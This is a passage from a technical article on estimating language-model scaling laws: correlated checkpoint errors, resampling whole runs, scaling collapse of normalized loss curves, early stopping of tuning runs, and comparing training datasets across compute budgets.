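Dropping the early checkpoints had the largest effect. With a thousand times more compute, the optimal model is 24 times larger on the frontier fitted to all checkpoints, but about 250 times larger on the one fitted only to checkpoints after 120 billion tokens. This is probably because every remaining checkpoint is far past the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Even the 2-billion-parameter models have 60 tokens per parameter by then. The best remaining checkpoint at each compute budget tends to come from the largest model that has just passed the cutoff. The size of that model grows in direct proportion to compute, which pushes the exponent towards 1.

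Cooldowns also changed the frontier's exponent, raising it by 0.10 relative to the uncooled checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens. This is the fairest comparison because the cooled models trained on 11 to 110 billion tokens. The formula's exponent hardly changed, but that stability doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. On the same full set of checkpoints, it differs from the frontier's exponent by 0.24.

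The choice of runs also affects the fit. McLeish and colleagues picked five of their models that resembled five of Hoffmann and colleagues' models, matched the token counts, and refitted the formula to each set of five. The exponent fell from 0.697 to 0.632 on their own data and rose from 0.513 to 0.612 on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. Choshen and colleagues had called five models "a safe bet" for predicting loss, but five may be too few for choosing a model size.

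A collection with many shapes also makes the frontier harder to draw, because some models are never the best at any amount of compute. If researchers take the lowest loss in each narrow band of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, many of the models they select are poor ones that had no good model nearby. McLeish and colleagues instead fitted a convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath all the curves, and kept only the points where the string touches a curve. The recommended shape then depends on whether loss is plotted against FLOP or GPU hours. The points mostly belonged to deep, narrow models when plotted against FLOP, but wide models did better against GPU hours because the training software ran them faster.

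### A thousand points from five runs

The standard formulas for error bars assume that each data point has an independent error. Checkpoints from one run break this assumption because each starts from the parameters of the one before it, and all of them share a random initialization, a data order and any flaw in the training setup. In an unlucky run, the losses at hundreds of checkpoints may all be slightly too high.

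Suppose there are five runs with 200 checkpoints each, and their parameter counts N are evenly spaced in log N from 10 million to 1 billion. For simplicity, assume that the effect of training length is already known and subtracted, and that the remaining loss falls linearly with log N. All checkpoints in a run share an error with a standard deviation of 0.008, like the seed noise in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. Each checkpoint also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.004.

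The shared error makes up a fraction ρ of the total variance:

ρ = 0.008²/(0.008² + 0.004²) = 0.8

With n points in groups of m, the number of independent points that would be equally informative is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.8) ≈ 6.2

The thousand checkpoints therefore carry about as much information as six independent measurements. If we treated them as independent and extended the line to a model with 10 billion parameters, the line's 95% interval there would be ±0.0017. The correct interval is ±0.021, about 13 times as wide. A researcher who used the narrow interval and then measured a loss 0.01 above the line would conclude that the scaling law had broken down, even though seed noise could explain the gap.

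The largest run affects the prediction most. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that when researchers extend a straight line, errors at the ends of the fitted range change the prediction most. In its example, an error in the 1-billion-parameter run moves the prediction by the error's full amount, while the same error in the middle run moves it a fifth as much. Saving more checkpoints from the largest run would not reduce this error, because the checkpoints would all share it.

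Checkpoints add information about the effect of training length. The difference in loss between an early and a late checkpoint of the same run cancels any error that is constant throughout the run, so a few long runs can give a good estimate of the shape of the data penalty, apart from distortion by the learning-rate schedule. These runs give much less information about how loss changes with model size. This is consistent with Choshen and colleagues' finding that using whole training curves improves the fit, and that adding more models, even small ones, also improves it. They recommend using a given budget to train more model sizes instead of repeating each size with several seeds.

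The number and spacing of checkpoints also affect the fit. If every checkpoint counts equally, a run with 200 checkpoints has ten times the influence of a run with 20. Spacing checkpoints evenly by token count also gives more weight to late training. In the Gemstones runs, about half of the checkpoints come from the last doubling of the training data, where the loss changes slowly. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving each run the same total weight and choosing checkpoints evenly spaced in the logarithm of the token count.

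### Resampling whole runs

A bootstrap can produce honest error bars if it resamples runs instead of checkpoints. For the five runs above, the procedure is:

1. Draw five runs at random with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the checkpoints of each drawn run and refit the formula.
3. Repeat many times, and use the middle 95% of the predictions as the interval.

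If the bootstrap drew 1,000 individual checkpoints instead of whole runs, the largest run would supply about 200 of them every time. Its error would affect every refit by about the same amount, so the interval would not reflect it. When the bootstrap draws whole runs, the largest run is missing from 33% of the samples, appears once in 41% and appears more than once in the rest. Its error then affects some refits more than others, so the predictions vary more and the interval widens.

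Five runs are too few for resampling to work well. An average sample contains only three or four different runs, which may not be enough to fit the constants for model size. The failed refits still show how much the original fit relies on one or two runs.

Some scaling studies already resample this way. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) refits its law to 1,500 samples of runs. In *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) trained models at each scale several times and used a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws samples in levels to reflect such grouping. Related runs can be put in larger groups. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) studies models that reuse the same layers several times, and resamples 24 groups, each containing all the runs with one compute budget and one architecture. Its main constant was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Separate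 fits to the low-budget and high-budget halves gave 0.44 and 0.49, both inside that interval.

A mixed-effects model, which is an alternative to resampling, gives each group its own random offset and estimates the typical size of the offsets together with the trend. *AI Cartography* (2026) fits such a model to benchmark results from many contributors. After accounting for model size, differences between contributors explained 3.0% of the variance in estimated ability.

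Neither method can measure seed noise if each model size has only one run, because an unusual run then looks the same as a real bend in the trend. Choshen and colleagues found that including Pythia's 2.8-billion-parameter model could make predictions worse. They tried to detect such models in advance by leaving out each size in turn and seeing which was hardest to predict, but in 58% of cases, removing that size harmed the final prediction more than removing any other.

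Repeated runs separate the two explanations. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, nine more times each with different seeds. Most runs behaved very similarly, but the extra runs revealed outliers. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures seed noise by averaging the last few checkpoints of each run and taking the standard deviation between runs. Measuring the spread among one run's last checkpoints takes much less compute, but it leaves out the error those checkpoints share. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026), which cites Choshen and colleagues' advice on checkpoints, trains every model five times and averages the predictions, which is practical for small models but rarely for large ones.

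### Stopping unpromising runs early

Intermediate checkpoints can also help researchers decide which runs to continue. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (Schram, Hiller and colleagues, 2026) adapts successive halving, a method for tuning training settings. All models first train with the same small amount of compute. Those with the lowest losses continue with a new share of the budget, the others stop, and the process repeats. The stopped runs' loss curves stay in the dataset.

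Plain halving favors small models because large ones initially improve more slowly per unit of compute and may be dropped before they overtake. Schram and colleagues therefore added a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses similarities between the loss curves to predict how each will continue. They then chose which models to keep training based on the lowest loss each was likely to reach within the remaining budget.

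They tested both versions on 90 training curves from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one setting, they chose 20 models with a total budget of 10^19 FLOP, 98.7% less than training all 20 to the end would have taken. Between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, the resulting frontiers were close to the one from the full curves. Increasing the budget tenfold did not bring the frontier from plain halving any closer to the full-curve frontier.

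Predicting the curves helped more with finding a good model than with fitting the scaling law. When plain halving missed the best available model, the Gaussian process found one with a loss 2% to 3% lower on average. But at the 10^19 budget, plain halving gave a frontier closer to the one from the full curves, whether it started with 5, 10 or 20 models. With ten times the budget, the Gaussian process gave a slightly closer frontier for all three starting numbers. These differences between frontiers were mostly smaller than the variation between trials.

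The savings are for a power law without an irreducible loss, fitted to a frontier over a limited range. Matching the law fitted to the full curves does not show that either law would hold for a much larger model. Runs stopped early have also not been through a cooldown, so the method suits runs at a constant learning rate, where researchers can branch a cooldown from any checkpoint they want to keep.

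Another way to save compute is to choose which runs to train. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, start with the runs that need the least compute and find several sets of constants that fit them about equally well. They then pick the run that should most reduce the uncertainty about large models per unit of compute, add its result and repeat. On 65 scaling-law problems from eight areas, the method often came close to the accuracy of fitting all the runs while using about 10% of the compute. It needed only 1% to find a learning rate and batch size that gave a low loss for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens.

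This method assumes that the formula is right and that each result has an independent error. Independence is a reasonable assumption in its tests because each candidate is a separate configuration. If neighboring checkpoints were added as candidates, the method would count each one as independent evidence and underestimate the uncertainty about the large models.

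## What training curves of different sizes have in common

Researchers can compare whole training curves instead of treating checkpoints as separate data points. The curves of a small model and a large one cover different ranges of loss and compute, but rescaling can make them nearly identical. A small run, which takes less compute, then shows how a large run should progress.

### Normalizing a curve

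Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled each curve in three steps:

1. Subtract the estimated irreducible loss, E, from every loss on the curve. This leaves the reducible loss.
2. Divide by the reducible loss at the end of the same run.
3. Plot the result against x, the fraction of the run's compute spent so far.

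The normalized loss is therefore

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − E)/(L(1) − E)

Suppose the irreducible loss E is 1.8 and a run's loss is 2.6 a quarter of the way through and 2.3 at the end. The normalized loss at x = 0.25 is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, so the reducible loss is still 60% higher than it will be at the end.

Qiu and colleagues trained models on three tasks. In two, transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters predicted either the next pixel in small grayscale images or the next character in records of chess games. In the third, simpler networks without attention learned an artificial mathematical function. Within each task, the models differed only in width. Their learning rates and starting parameters followed the μP rules, which keep training similar across widths.

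They first trained every model size at a constant learning rate with five random seeds and used the compute frontier to find the best number of training tokens for each size. They then trained each model for its own best length and estimated E by fitting a power law plus a constant to the final losses. After normalization, the curves for all sizes fell almost exactly on one curve, which physicists call scaling collapse. The shared curve differed between tasks and between learning-rate schedules.

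### Why model size cancels

At a constant learning rate, a sum of two power laws describes the loss curves on the image task well, apart from the earliest part of training. With N and D in units that make both coefficients 1, the loss at the end of a run is

L = E + N^(−ν) + D^(−μ)

This is the additive formula with ν and μ in place of α and β. The best split of compute between size and data satisfies νN^(−ν) = μD^(−μ). With r = ν/μ, this becomes D^(−μ) = r·N^(−ν), so under the best split the data penalty is r times the size penalty at every model size.

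After a fraction x of the run, the model has processed xD tokens, and its data penalty is x^(−μ)·D^(−μ), or r·x^(−μ)·N^(−ν). The normalized loss is

ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−μ)·N^(−ν) + N^(−ν))/(r·N^(−ν) + N^(−ν)) = (r·x^(−μ) + 1)/(r + 1)

The model size N cancels out, so ℓ is the same for models of every size at the same fraction of training. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, r is 0.95, and ℓ is 1.64 a tenth of the way through training and 1.14 halfway through.

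A wrong value of E breaks the cancellation because it adds the same constant to the top and bottom of the fraction. That constant matters more for large models, whose reducible loss is smaller. The cancellation also breaks if the number of tokens grows at the wrong rate with model size. If it grows too fast, the data penalty shrinks faster than the size penalty, and the curves of larger models flatten too early.

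The table shows both effects a tenth of the way through training, under the refitted Chinchilla formula. In the last row, the smaller model trains on its best number of tokens.

| Setup | Normalized loss, 100 million parameters | Normalized loss, 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct E, tokens grow as N^0.95 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| E set to 1.69 instead of 1.82 | 1.60 | 1.46 |
| Tokens grow as N^1.15 | 1.64 | 1.53 |

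Qiu and colleagues found both effects in their experiments. On the image task, the curves separated when E was far from its fitted value. On chess, raising the exponent for the number of tokens from its best value of 1.02 to 1.2 shifted the curves of larger models downward, although the final losses were only slightly worse. In the third task, using the same learning rate for every width also separated the curves, even among small networks with almost identical final losses. Normalized curves can therefore reveal a badly scaled setting that is hard to detect from final losses.

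Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing how fast data should grow with model size by how well the curves match, which would use every point on the curves instead of a few points on the frontier. But this can't determine the best amount of data, because if every model trained on twice its best number of tokens, r would change to r·2^(−μ) for all of them and model size would still cancel.

### Measuring the match

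Qiu and colleagues defined the collapse deviation at each x as the standard deviation of the normalized losses across all sizes and seeds, divided by their mean. They compared it with seed noise, which is the same ratio for the reducible losses of one model size trained with different seeds.

At a constant learning rate, the deviation was about as large as the seed noise for most of training, so models of different sizes differed about as much as repeated runs of one size. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the deviation fell below the seed noise, in some cases for the whole second half of the run.

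The normalized curves can differ by less than the seed noise because each run is divided by its own final loss. Suppose an unlucky seed leaves a run's reducible loss 1% above average halfway through training and 0.9% above average at the end. Dividing by the final value leaves the normalized curve only about 0.1% too high at the halfway point. The remaining noise comes from training between x and the end. A decaying learning rate reduces this noise because later updates are smaller.

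For the later part of training, Qiu and colleagues derived a deviation proportional to √(η·s), where η is the current learning rate and s is the share of the run's total learning rate still to come. Halfway through a linear decay to zero, η is half its peak and s is a quarter. Halfway through a run with a constant rate, η is at its peak and s is a half, so the deviation should be twice as large as with linear decay. Three-quarters of the way through, it should be four times as large. The rule fitted their measurements on the image task for many schedules.

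The normalization uses the large model's final loss, so the match does not mean that a small model can predict that loss more accurately than seed noise allows. If Qiu and colleagues had divided by the average final loss across seeds, the deviation would have been about as large as the seed noise.

Some of the agreement also follows from how the curves are constructed. Every normalized curve ends at 1, so the deviation there is always zero. The slopes at the end can also match automatically. At a constant learning rate, each model's curve is tangent to the compute frontier at the model's best training length, so if the frontier's reducible loss follows a power law, all the normalized curves have the same slope at x = 1. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that slope is −0.178, the negative of the frontier's exponent. Agreement near the end is therefore weak evidence that the curves share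 a shape, so the test has to rely on their early and middle parts.

### Collapse in language models

Qiu and colleagues trained small models without weight decay, which most language models use. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the method under more realistic conditions at the AI chip company Cerebras. They analyzed about 600 training curves from models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, then trained a new model family, Celerity, with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters.

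They found that curves of different sizes match when the runs have three things in common:

- the learning-rate schedule, as a function of the fraction of training completed
- the number of tokens per parameter
- the optimizer's timescale

The timescale comes from weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Old updates gradually fade, so the parameters are roughly a moving average of recent updates. As a fraction of the whole run, this average reaches back

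τ = B/(ηλD)

Here B is the number of tokens per batch, η is the peak learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. A τ of 0.2 means that the optimizer averages over about a fifth of the run. In models with 610 million parameters, changes to B, η or λ that changed τ by the same amount had almost the same effect on the curve's shape.

More tokens per parameter make the normalized curve drop earlier and stay flat for longer. The curves of Meta's Llama 2 models, which differ in both tokens per parameter and τ, did not match one another. The Celerity models were trained in groups with 20, 80 or 234 tokens per parameter, and each group used the value of τ that had worked best for that ratio in earlier experiments. At 80 tokens per parameter, the curves for different model sizes matched closely. At 20, they differed slightly early on, probably because the learning-rate warmup took up different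 fractions of the runs.

Holding tokens per parameter fixed is nearly the same as Qiu and colleagues' condition, because the best amount of data grows almost in proportion to model size. But Bergsma and colleagues normalized by the final loss without subtracting E, because this gave the best match.

This is hard to reconcile with the theory. For the smallest and largest Celerity models at 80 tokens per parameter, the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts total losses 17% and 8% above their final values, respectively, a tenth of the way through training. With E subtracted, it predicts 50% and 49%. The formula does not include the learning-rate schedule, which may partly explain the mismatch, but Bergsma and colleagues leave the question open.

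### Checking a run before it finishes

Normalizing a curve requires the final loss, which isn't known until the run ends. Bergsma and colleagues considered predicting it with a power law fitted to smaller models, but instead they chose the divisor that best aligns the run with the smallest model's normalized curve between 25% and 50% of training. For example, if the small model's normalized curve is at 1.10 when the large model's loss is 2.42 at the same point in training, the implied final loss is 2.42 / 1.10 = 2.20. Any gap between the two curves after that stretch is a warning that something may have changed.

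Comparing training curves across model sizes helped reveal a fault in a Celerity model with 1.8 billion parameters. The problem became visible in the raw loss curve only after 90% of training, and even then only with smoothing. Comparison with the 500-million-parameter model's curve showed that the run had started to drift at about 60%.

Because the drift had started earlier, repetition in the last part of the data could not have caused it. The timing suggested that the cause was a restart of the job on a different hardware allocation. Bergsma and colleagues then tried different batch sizes and measured how far each run departed from the reference. They traced the drift to a numerical error in the loss calculation, which appeared only when the hardware processed batches in pieces of certain sizes. After fixing the code, they restarted from before the drift, and the run followed the reference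 closely.

A curve can depart from the reference even when the code has no fault. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training losses fell below the reference late in the run, while their losses on held-out text stayed close to projections, because the models had improved disproportionately on their own training data. Loss spikes can also push a curve off the reference for a while.

### Stopping tuning runs early

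The same alignment can reduce the compute needed to choose settings such as batch size and weight decay for a large model. Bergsma and colleagues propose this procedure:

1. Work out the schedule, tokens per parameter and τ for each setting under consideration.
2. Train a small model, with about 100 million parameters, for each combination and normalize its curve.
3. Train the large model with each setting for only part of the run.
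4. Find the divisor that best aligns each partial curve with the matching small one. The divisor is the predicted final loss.
5. Choose the setting with the lowest prediction.

At a fixed number of tokens per parameter, a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth of the data and so a hundredth of the compute.

A formula fitted to curves from many small models can also replace a small run that exactly matches each setting. Bergsma and colleagues used 112 curves from their 111-million-parameter models to fit a formula that predicts the normalized curve from the schedule, τ and tokens per parameter. Excluding the first fifth of training, the formula's average error was 1.4% on the curves used for the fit and 0.5% on seven curves from 3.3-billion-parameter models.

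They used these predicted curves to choose the weight decay for two large models. For the model with 1.7 billion parameters, they could stop after 30% of training and pick a setting whose final loss was almost as low as the best. For the model with 3.3 billion, they could stop after 10%. Picking whichever run had the lowest loss so far worked early in training for the larger model but failed for the smaller one.

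Comparing losses partway through training is misleading when the runs have different values of τ. If researchers vary the batch size but not the weight decay, τ changes and the normalized curves cross, so the run with the lowest loss halfway through may not have the lowest loss at the end. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to keep τ fixed, the curves stayed in the same order, and the team could identify the best batch size after about 25% of training.

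The predictions were poor for a 1.7-billion-parameter model with batches of 8,064 sequences. Its loss was so noisy during the first 60% of training that even a smoothed curve did not follow the expected shape.

*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* describes an alternative that needs no smaller model. This method fits curves such as power laws and exponentials to the early part of a run and extends them to the end. It must predict the flattening from that early data alone, whereas a reference curve comes from a finished run and already shows the flattening.

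### Larger models and image generators

In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence compared much larger runs, in which four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate. The largest conventional model had 32 billion parameters. Another had 36 billion but used fewer than 5 billion for each token. The team divided each model's loss by its final loss and found that all four followed nearly the same curve, but did not report how much they deviated.

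The models were trained on about 680 to 5,800 tokens per parameter, counting only the parameters active for each token, so they did not meet Bergsma and colleagues' condition. The team instead made τ smaller for models with more tokens per parameter.

The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because dividing by the total loss hides differences between such long runs. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that, a tenth of the way through training, the total loss is 1.8% above its final value for the 3.7-billion-parameter model and 1.9% above it for the 32-billion-parameter model. With E subtracted, the figures are 14% and 27%. The formula's constants come from different data, so these percentages are rough. The match does suggest that the optimizer settings did not distort the curves differently at different sizes, whereas they seem to have done so in Llama 2.

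In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the training curves of diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into images, collapse. They normalized the curves of six models from a family that ranges from 60 million to 2 billion parameters. They trained all six at a constant learning rate and compared the curves up to 200 image tokens per parameter, the ratio they had found to be best. Like Qiu and colleagues, they subtracted the irreducible loss.

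Only the three smallest models, with up to 250 million parameters, were trained with several seeds, so the deviation could be compared with seed noise only for those. The deviation reached the level of the seed noise within the first 15% of training and stayed at or below it. Diffusion losses are very noisy, however, which makes this test easier to pass. In one model, the variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the improvement in reducible loss over 10,000 steps, and the comparison needed a moving average.

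The collapse alone doesn't support Chickering and colleagues' conclusion that their models are at or near the best ratio of data to size, since training at any constant multiple of the best number of tokens would also produce it. Their separate comparison of losses at equal compute is stronger evidence. They excluded the 60-million-parameter model from their main scaling law as an outlier, yet its normalized curve matched the others. Dividing by a model's own final loss removes any error in the overall level of its reducible loss, so a normalized curve can't show whether that level fits the scaling law.

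### Different schedules and different data

A reference curve applies only to runs with the same learning rate schedule. Bergsma and colleagues trained models of several sizes with a constant learning rate, a linear decay to a tenth of the peak and a linear decay to zero. Within each schedule, the curves had roughly the same shape across sizes, but the shape differed between schedules. If the reference run has a cooldown and the large run does not, the alignment will predict a final drop in loss that doesn't happen. The method therefore can't put unfinished runs with different schedules on a common scale.

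Normalization doesn't make losses on different datasets comparable either. Bergsma and colleagues compared Celerity with their earlier models, which had a different data mixture, vocabulary and context length. At 20 tokens per parameter and similar values of τ, the normalized curves matched loosely. This suggests that the curve's shape is fairly robust, but it doesn't show which dataset produces the better model, because normalization removes the difference in final loss.

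Changing the data during a run also makes its training curve harder to compare with others. The K2 Team switched the data mixture partway through training its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters. The loss rose from an average of 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch to 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. The team also reset the optimizer and warmed up the learning rate again, so the jump has more than one possible cause. A monitor that compared this run with a model trained on a single mixture would report a fault.

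Measuring the loss on fixed held-out text avoids jumps caused only by new training text being easier or harder to predict. Bergsma and colleagues measured it on 493 million held-out tokens after every 5% of training for four Celerity models. The normalized curves matched except at the first few checkpoints. Those models were trained on a single data mixture throughout. If a new mixture changes how quickly a model learns, the reference run needs the same switch at the same fraction of training.

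## Comparing runs trained on different data

A model with a billion parameters uses the same compute on 20 billion tokens of web pages as on 20 billion tokens of code. The two runs therefore end at the same point on the compute axis, and normalizing their curves would remove the difference in final loss. Researchers have to compare the unnormalized losses to find out which data is better. They usually compare data recipes, each consisting of a dataset and the filtering, deduplication and mixing that produced it.

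### Why equal compute is not enough

Runs trained on different data have to be compared on the same test text, and the choice of text can change which data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, used published results to compare models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a mixture that includes code. They plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, against loss. The RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored higher at a given loss on code in 100 programming languages. A model trained on little code probably has to become very good at English before it reaches a given loss on code, which would explain the reversal.

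Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that makes longer tokens gives a higher loss per token even if the model is just as good. Bits per byte corrects for this by spreading the loss over the bytes of the text:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

The factor ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.40 with 4 bytes per token, and another has a loss of 2.80 with 5 bytes per token. The first uses 0.87 bits per byte and the second 0.81, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

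Bits per byte puts two models' losses in the same unit, but the difference between them may still come partly from their tokenizers. Many papers call the measure independent of the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) disputes this because bits per byte equals tokens per byte times bits per token, and the tokenizer affects both. Using one tokenizer for every run avoids this problem.

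Token counts aren't equivalent across datasets, even with a shared tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) argues that scaling results depend on the compression rate, the average number of bytes per token in a dataset. If a tokenizer averages 4.5 bytes per token on web pages and 3 on code, 10 billion tokens cover 45 gigabytes of web pages but only 30 gigabytes of code.

Datasets also differ in their irreducible loss. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (*Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, 2024) fitted scaling laws to six datasets with the same tokenizer and estimated values from 0.85 for code to 2.17 for general web pages. A loss of 2.2 is therefore close to the minimum for the web pages but far above it for the code. Subtracting the irreducible loss shows how close each model is to the minimum for its dataset, but not which model is more useful.

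A small dataset can look better in a short test than it will in a longer run, because the test ends before any data repeats. Suppose a strict filter keeps 50 billion tokens of a 500-billion-token dataset. A 20-billion-token test repeats no text from either version, but a 200-billion-token run goes through the filtered version four times without using up the original. Repetition can also affect just one part of a mixture, which the total token count would not show. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points to work on overfitting when developers repeat a small specialist dataset inside a larger mixture.

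### Settings that suit one dataset

Differences in training settings can affect scores as much as differences in data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) compared their 1.7-billion-parameter models with Hugging Face models of the same size, using average scores over 11 benchmarks. Both groups had trained models on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

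| Training data | Nezhurina and colleagues | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.548 | 0.506 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.567 | 0.541 |

FineWeb-Edu gave the better model in each group. But someone who compared only the first group's C4 model with the second group's FineWeb-Edu model would have concluded that C4 was better, even though that C4 model used 14% less compute.

Using the same settings for every dataset avoids this mistake but can favor the dataset that those settings suit. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web dataset, and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates. They used two similar, typical learning rates. DCLM gave the lower test loss at the lower rate, but the ranking reversed at the slightly higher one.

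They explain the reversal with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the test loss by about

−η·g + ½η²·h

Here g measures how well the update lines up with the direction that lowers the test loss, and h measures how sharply the test loss curves upward along the update. Suppose one dataset has g = 1.0 and h = 8, and another has g = 0.9 and h = 4. The first lowers the test loss more than the second when η is below 0.05, and less when η is above 0.05.

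Tuning the settings for each dataset is thorough but takes many runs. Wang and colleagues propose training the small models at a very low learning rate instead, so that the η² term hardly matters. In their tests on 23 data recipes, they used a learning rate at least 30 times lower than the usual 0.0003 for the 125-million-parameter models. The resulting ranking of recipes correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe.

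Models trained this way learn very little, so their losses don't belong in a scaling law with ordinary runs. The ranking also depends mainly on g, which reflects how much the training data resembles the test text. Both rankings in this experiment used the same test text, a mixed collection called the Pile, and a different text could change the order.

### When the better dataset changes with compute

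Even with a shared test text, one tokenizer, no repetition and well-tuned settings, the better dataset at one budget can be the worse one at another. Let x be the training compute divided by 10^18 FLOP, and suppose that two datasets give these losses on the same test text:

- Dataset A: L = 2.10 + 0.90·x^(−0.2)
- Dataset B: L = 2.20 + 0.75·x^(−0.2)

The loss floors can differ even though the test text is the same. If B lacks some subjects the text covers, more training on B won't teach them. The run on B starts ahead because its reducible loss is smaller.

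| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with A | Loss with B | Better dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 3.000 | 2.950 | B, by 0.050 |
| 10^19 | 2.668 | 2.673 | A, by 0.005 |
| 10^20 | 2.458 | 2.499 | A, by 0.040 |
| 10^21 | 2.326 | 2.388 | A, by 0.062 |
| no limit | 2.100 | 2.200 | A, by 0.100 |

The curves cross where 0.15·x^(−0.2) = 0.10. This gives x = 1.5^5, or about 7.6, so the crossing is at 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP and a loss of 2.70.

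The gap is larger when expressed as compute. At 10^18 FLOP, A needs 33% more compute to match B, but at 10^21 FLOP, B needs about 7.5 times as much compute to match A. A claim that switching datasets is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor therefore holds only near the compute budget at which the factor was measured.

Someone who tested only at 10^18 FLOP would pick B and see no sign that A later overtakes it. Adding a test at 10^17 FLOP, where B leads by 0.138, would show that the lead is shrinking. Extrapolating the lead linearly in log compute correctly predicts that A will overtake B, but puts the crossing at 3.7 × 10^18 FLOP, about half the true value.

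Nezhurina and colleagues found what may be a real change in dataset ranking with model size. They trained models with 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters on nine datasets, using 300 billion tokens for each run. Eight of the datasets mostly kept their order in average benchmark score as model size increased. The ninth, MixtureVitae, was near the bottom at the smallest size but almost level with FineWeb-Edu at the largest.

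MixtureVitae contains a lot of math, code, reasoning and instruction text, and nearly all the ground it gained on FineWeb-Edu came from two benchmarks where such data seems to help. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu still led 0.64 to 0.59 at the largest size. The smallest models may have been too weak for MixtureVitae's advantage to appear on those two benchmarks, so the change in rank doesn't show that the losses crossed.

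The settings could also have affected the ranking, since Nezhurina and colleagues tuned them only on C4 and FineWeb-Edu. They warn that a badly trained small model makes a trend look steep, which could be mistaken for a sign that the dataset scales unusually well.

### Predicting one loss from another

If the loss on one dataset predicts the loss on another, a team can reuse an existing scaling law instead of fitting a new one from scratch. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with 528 models, 88 on each of six datasets. The models had 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained with between 2 × 10^17 and 4.84 × 10^19 FLOP. Each run had its own cosine schedule, and the analysis used only its final loss.

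They paired models that had the same number of parameters N and the same number of training tokens D but had trained on different datasets. They then compared the two losses, each measured on the model's own kind of data. A shifted power law described the relation:

L₁ ≈ K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

L₀ and L₁ are the losses on the two datasets, and E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses, which come from separate scaling-law fits. Only K and κ are fitted to the pairs. K sets the relative level of the reducible losses. The two reducible losses fall in proportion if κ is 1, and the second falls faster if κ is above 1.

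In the fit from FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, a dataset of code, K was 0.63 and κ was 1.10. E₀ is 1.97, so a model with a loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu has a reducible loss of 1.00. The predicted loss of its partner on StarCoder is 0.63 × 1.00^1.10 + 0.85 = 1.48. If more compute halves the reducible loss on FineWeb-Edu to 0.50, the predicted loss on StarCoder falls to 0.63 × 0.50^1.10 + 0.85 = 1.14.

Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. Both extremes of κ came from the pair StarCoder and SlimPajama, one for each choice of starting dataset. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that κ was far enough from 1 in such cases that a straight line extrapolated much worse.

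To test the relation beyond the fitted range, a 3.3-billion-parameter model was trained on each dataset with 10^21 FLOP, about 20 times the largest budget in the fit. The curves predicted the losses of these models well. The datasets were as different as web pages and code, but the test included only one large model per dataset. Every run also used the same tokenizer, learning rate and batch size, so the constants could change with other settings.

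### Whether the best model size depends on the data

For a given pair of datasets, the relation implies that L₁ rises whenever L₀ rises, so the model size that gives the lowest L₀ at a fixed compute budget also gives the lowest L₁. If the relation held exactly, the best model size at that budget would be the same for every dataset.

The additive formula from Hoffmann and colleagues generally doesn't fit this picture, because raising a sum of two power laws to the power κ doesn't give another sum of two power laws. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore used

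L = E + ((A/N)^(α/β) + B/D)^β

Multiplying the reducible part by K and raising it to a power gives a formula of the same form with new constants. This formula is a special case of the Skaling law, with the exponent on D inside the parentheses fixed at 1. The general Skaling law also keeps its form under these operations.

The table shows the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute, from separate fits to each dataset.

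| Dataset | Main content | Irreducible loss | Exponent, formula above | Exponent, additive formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.17 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 1.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
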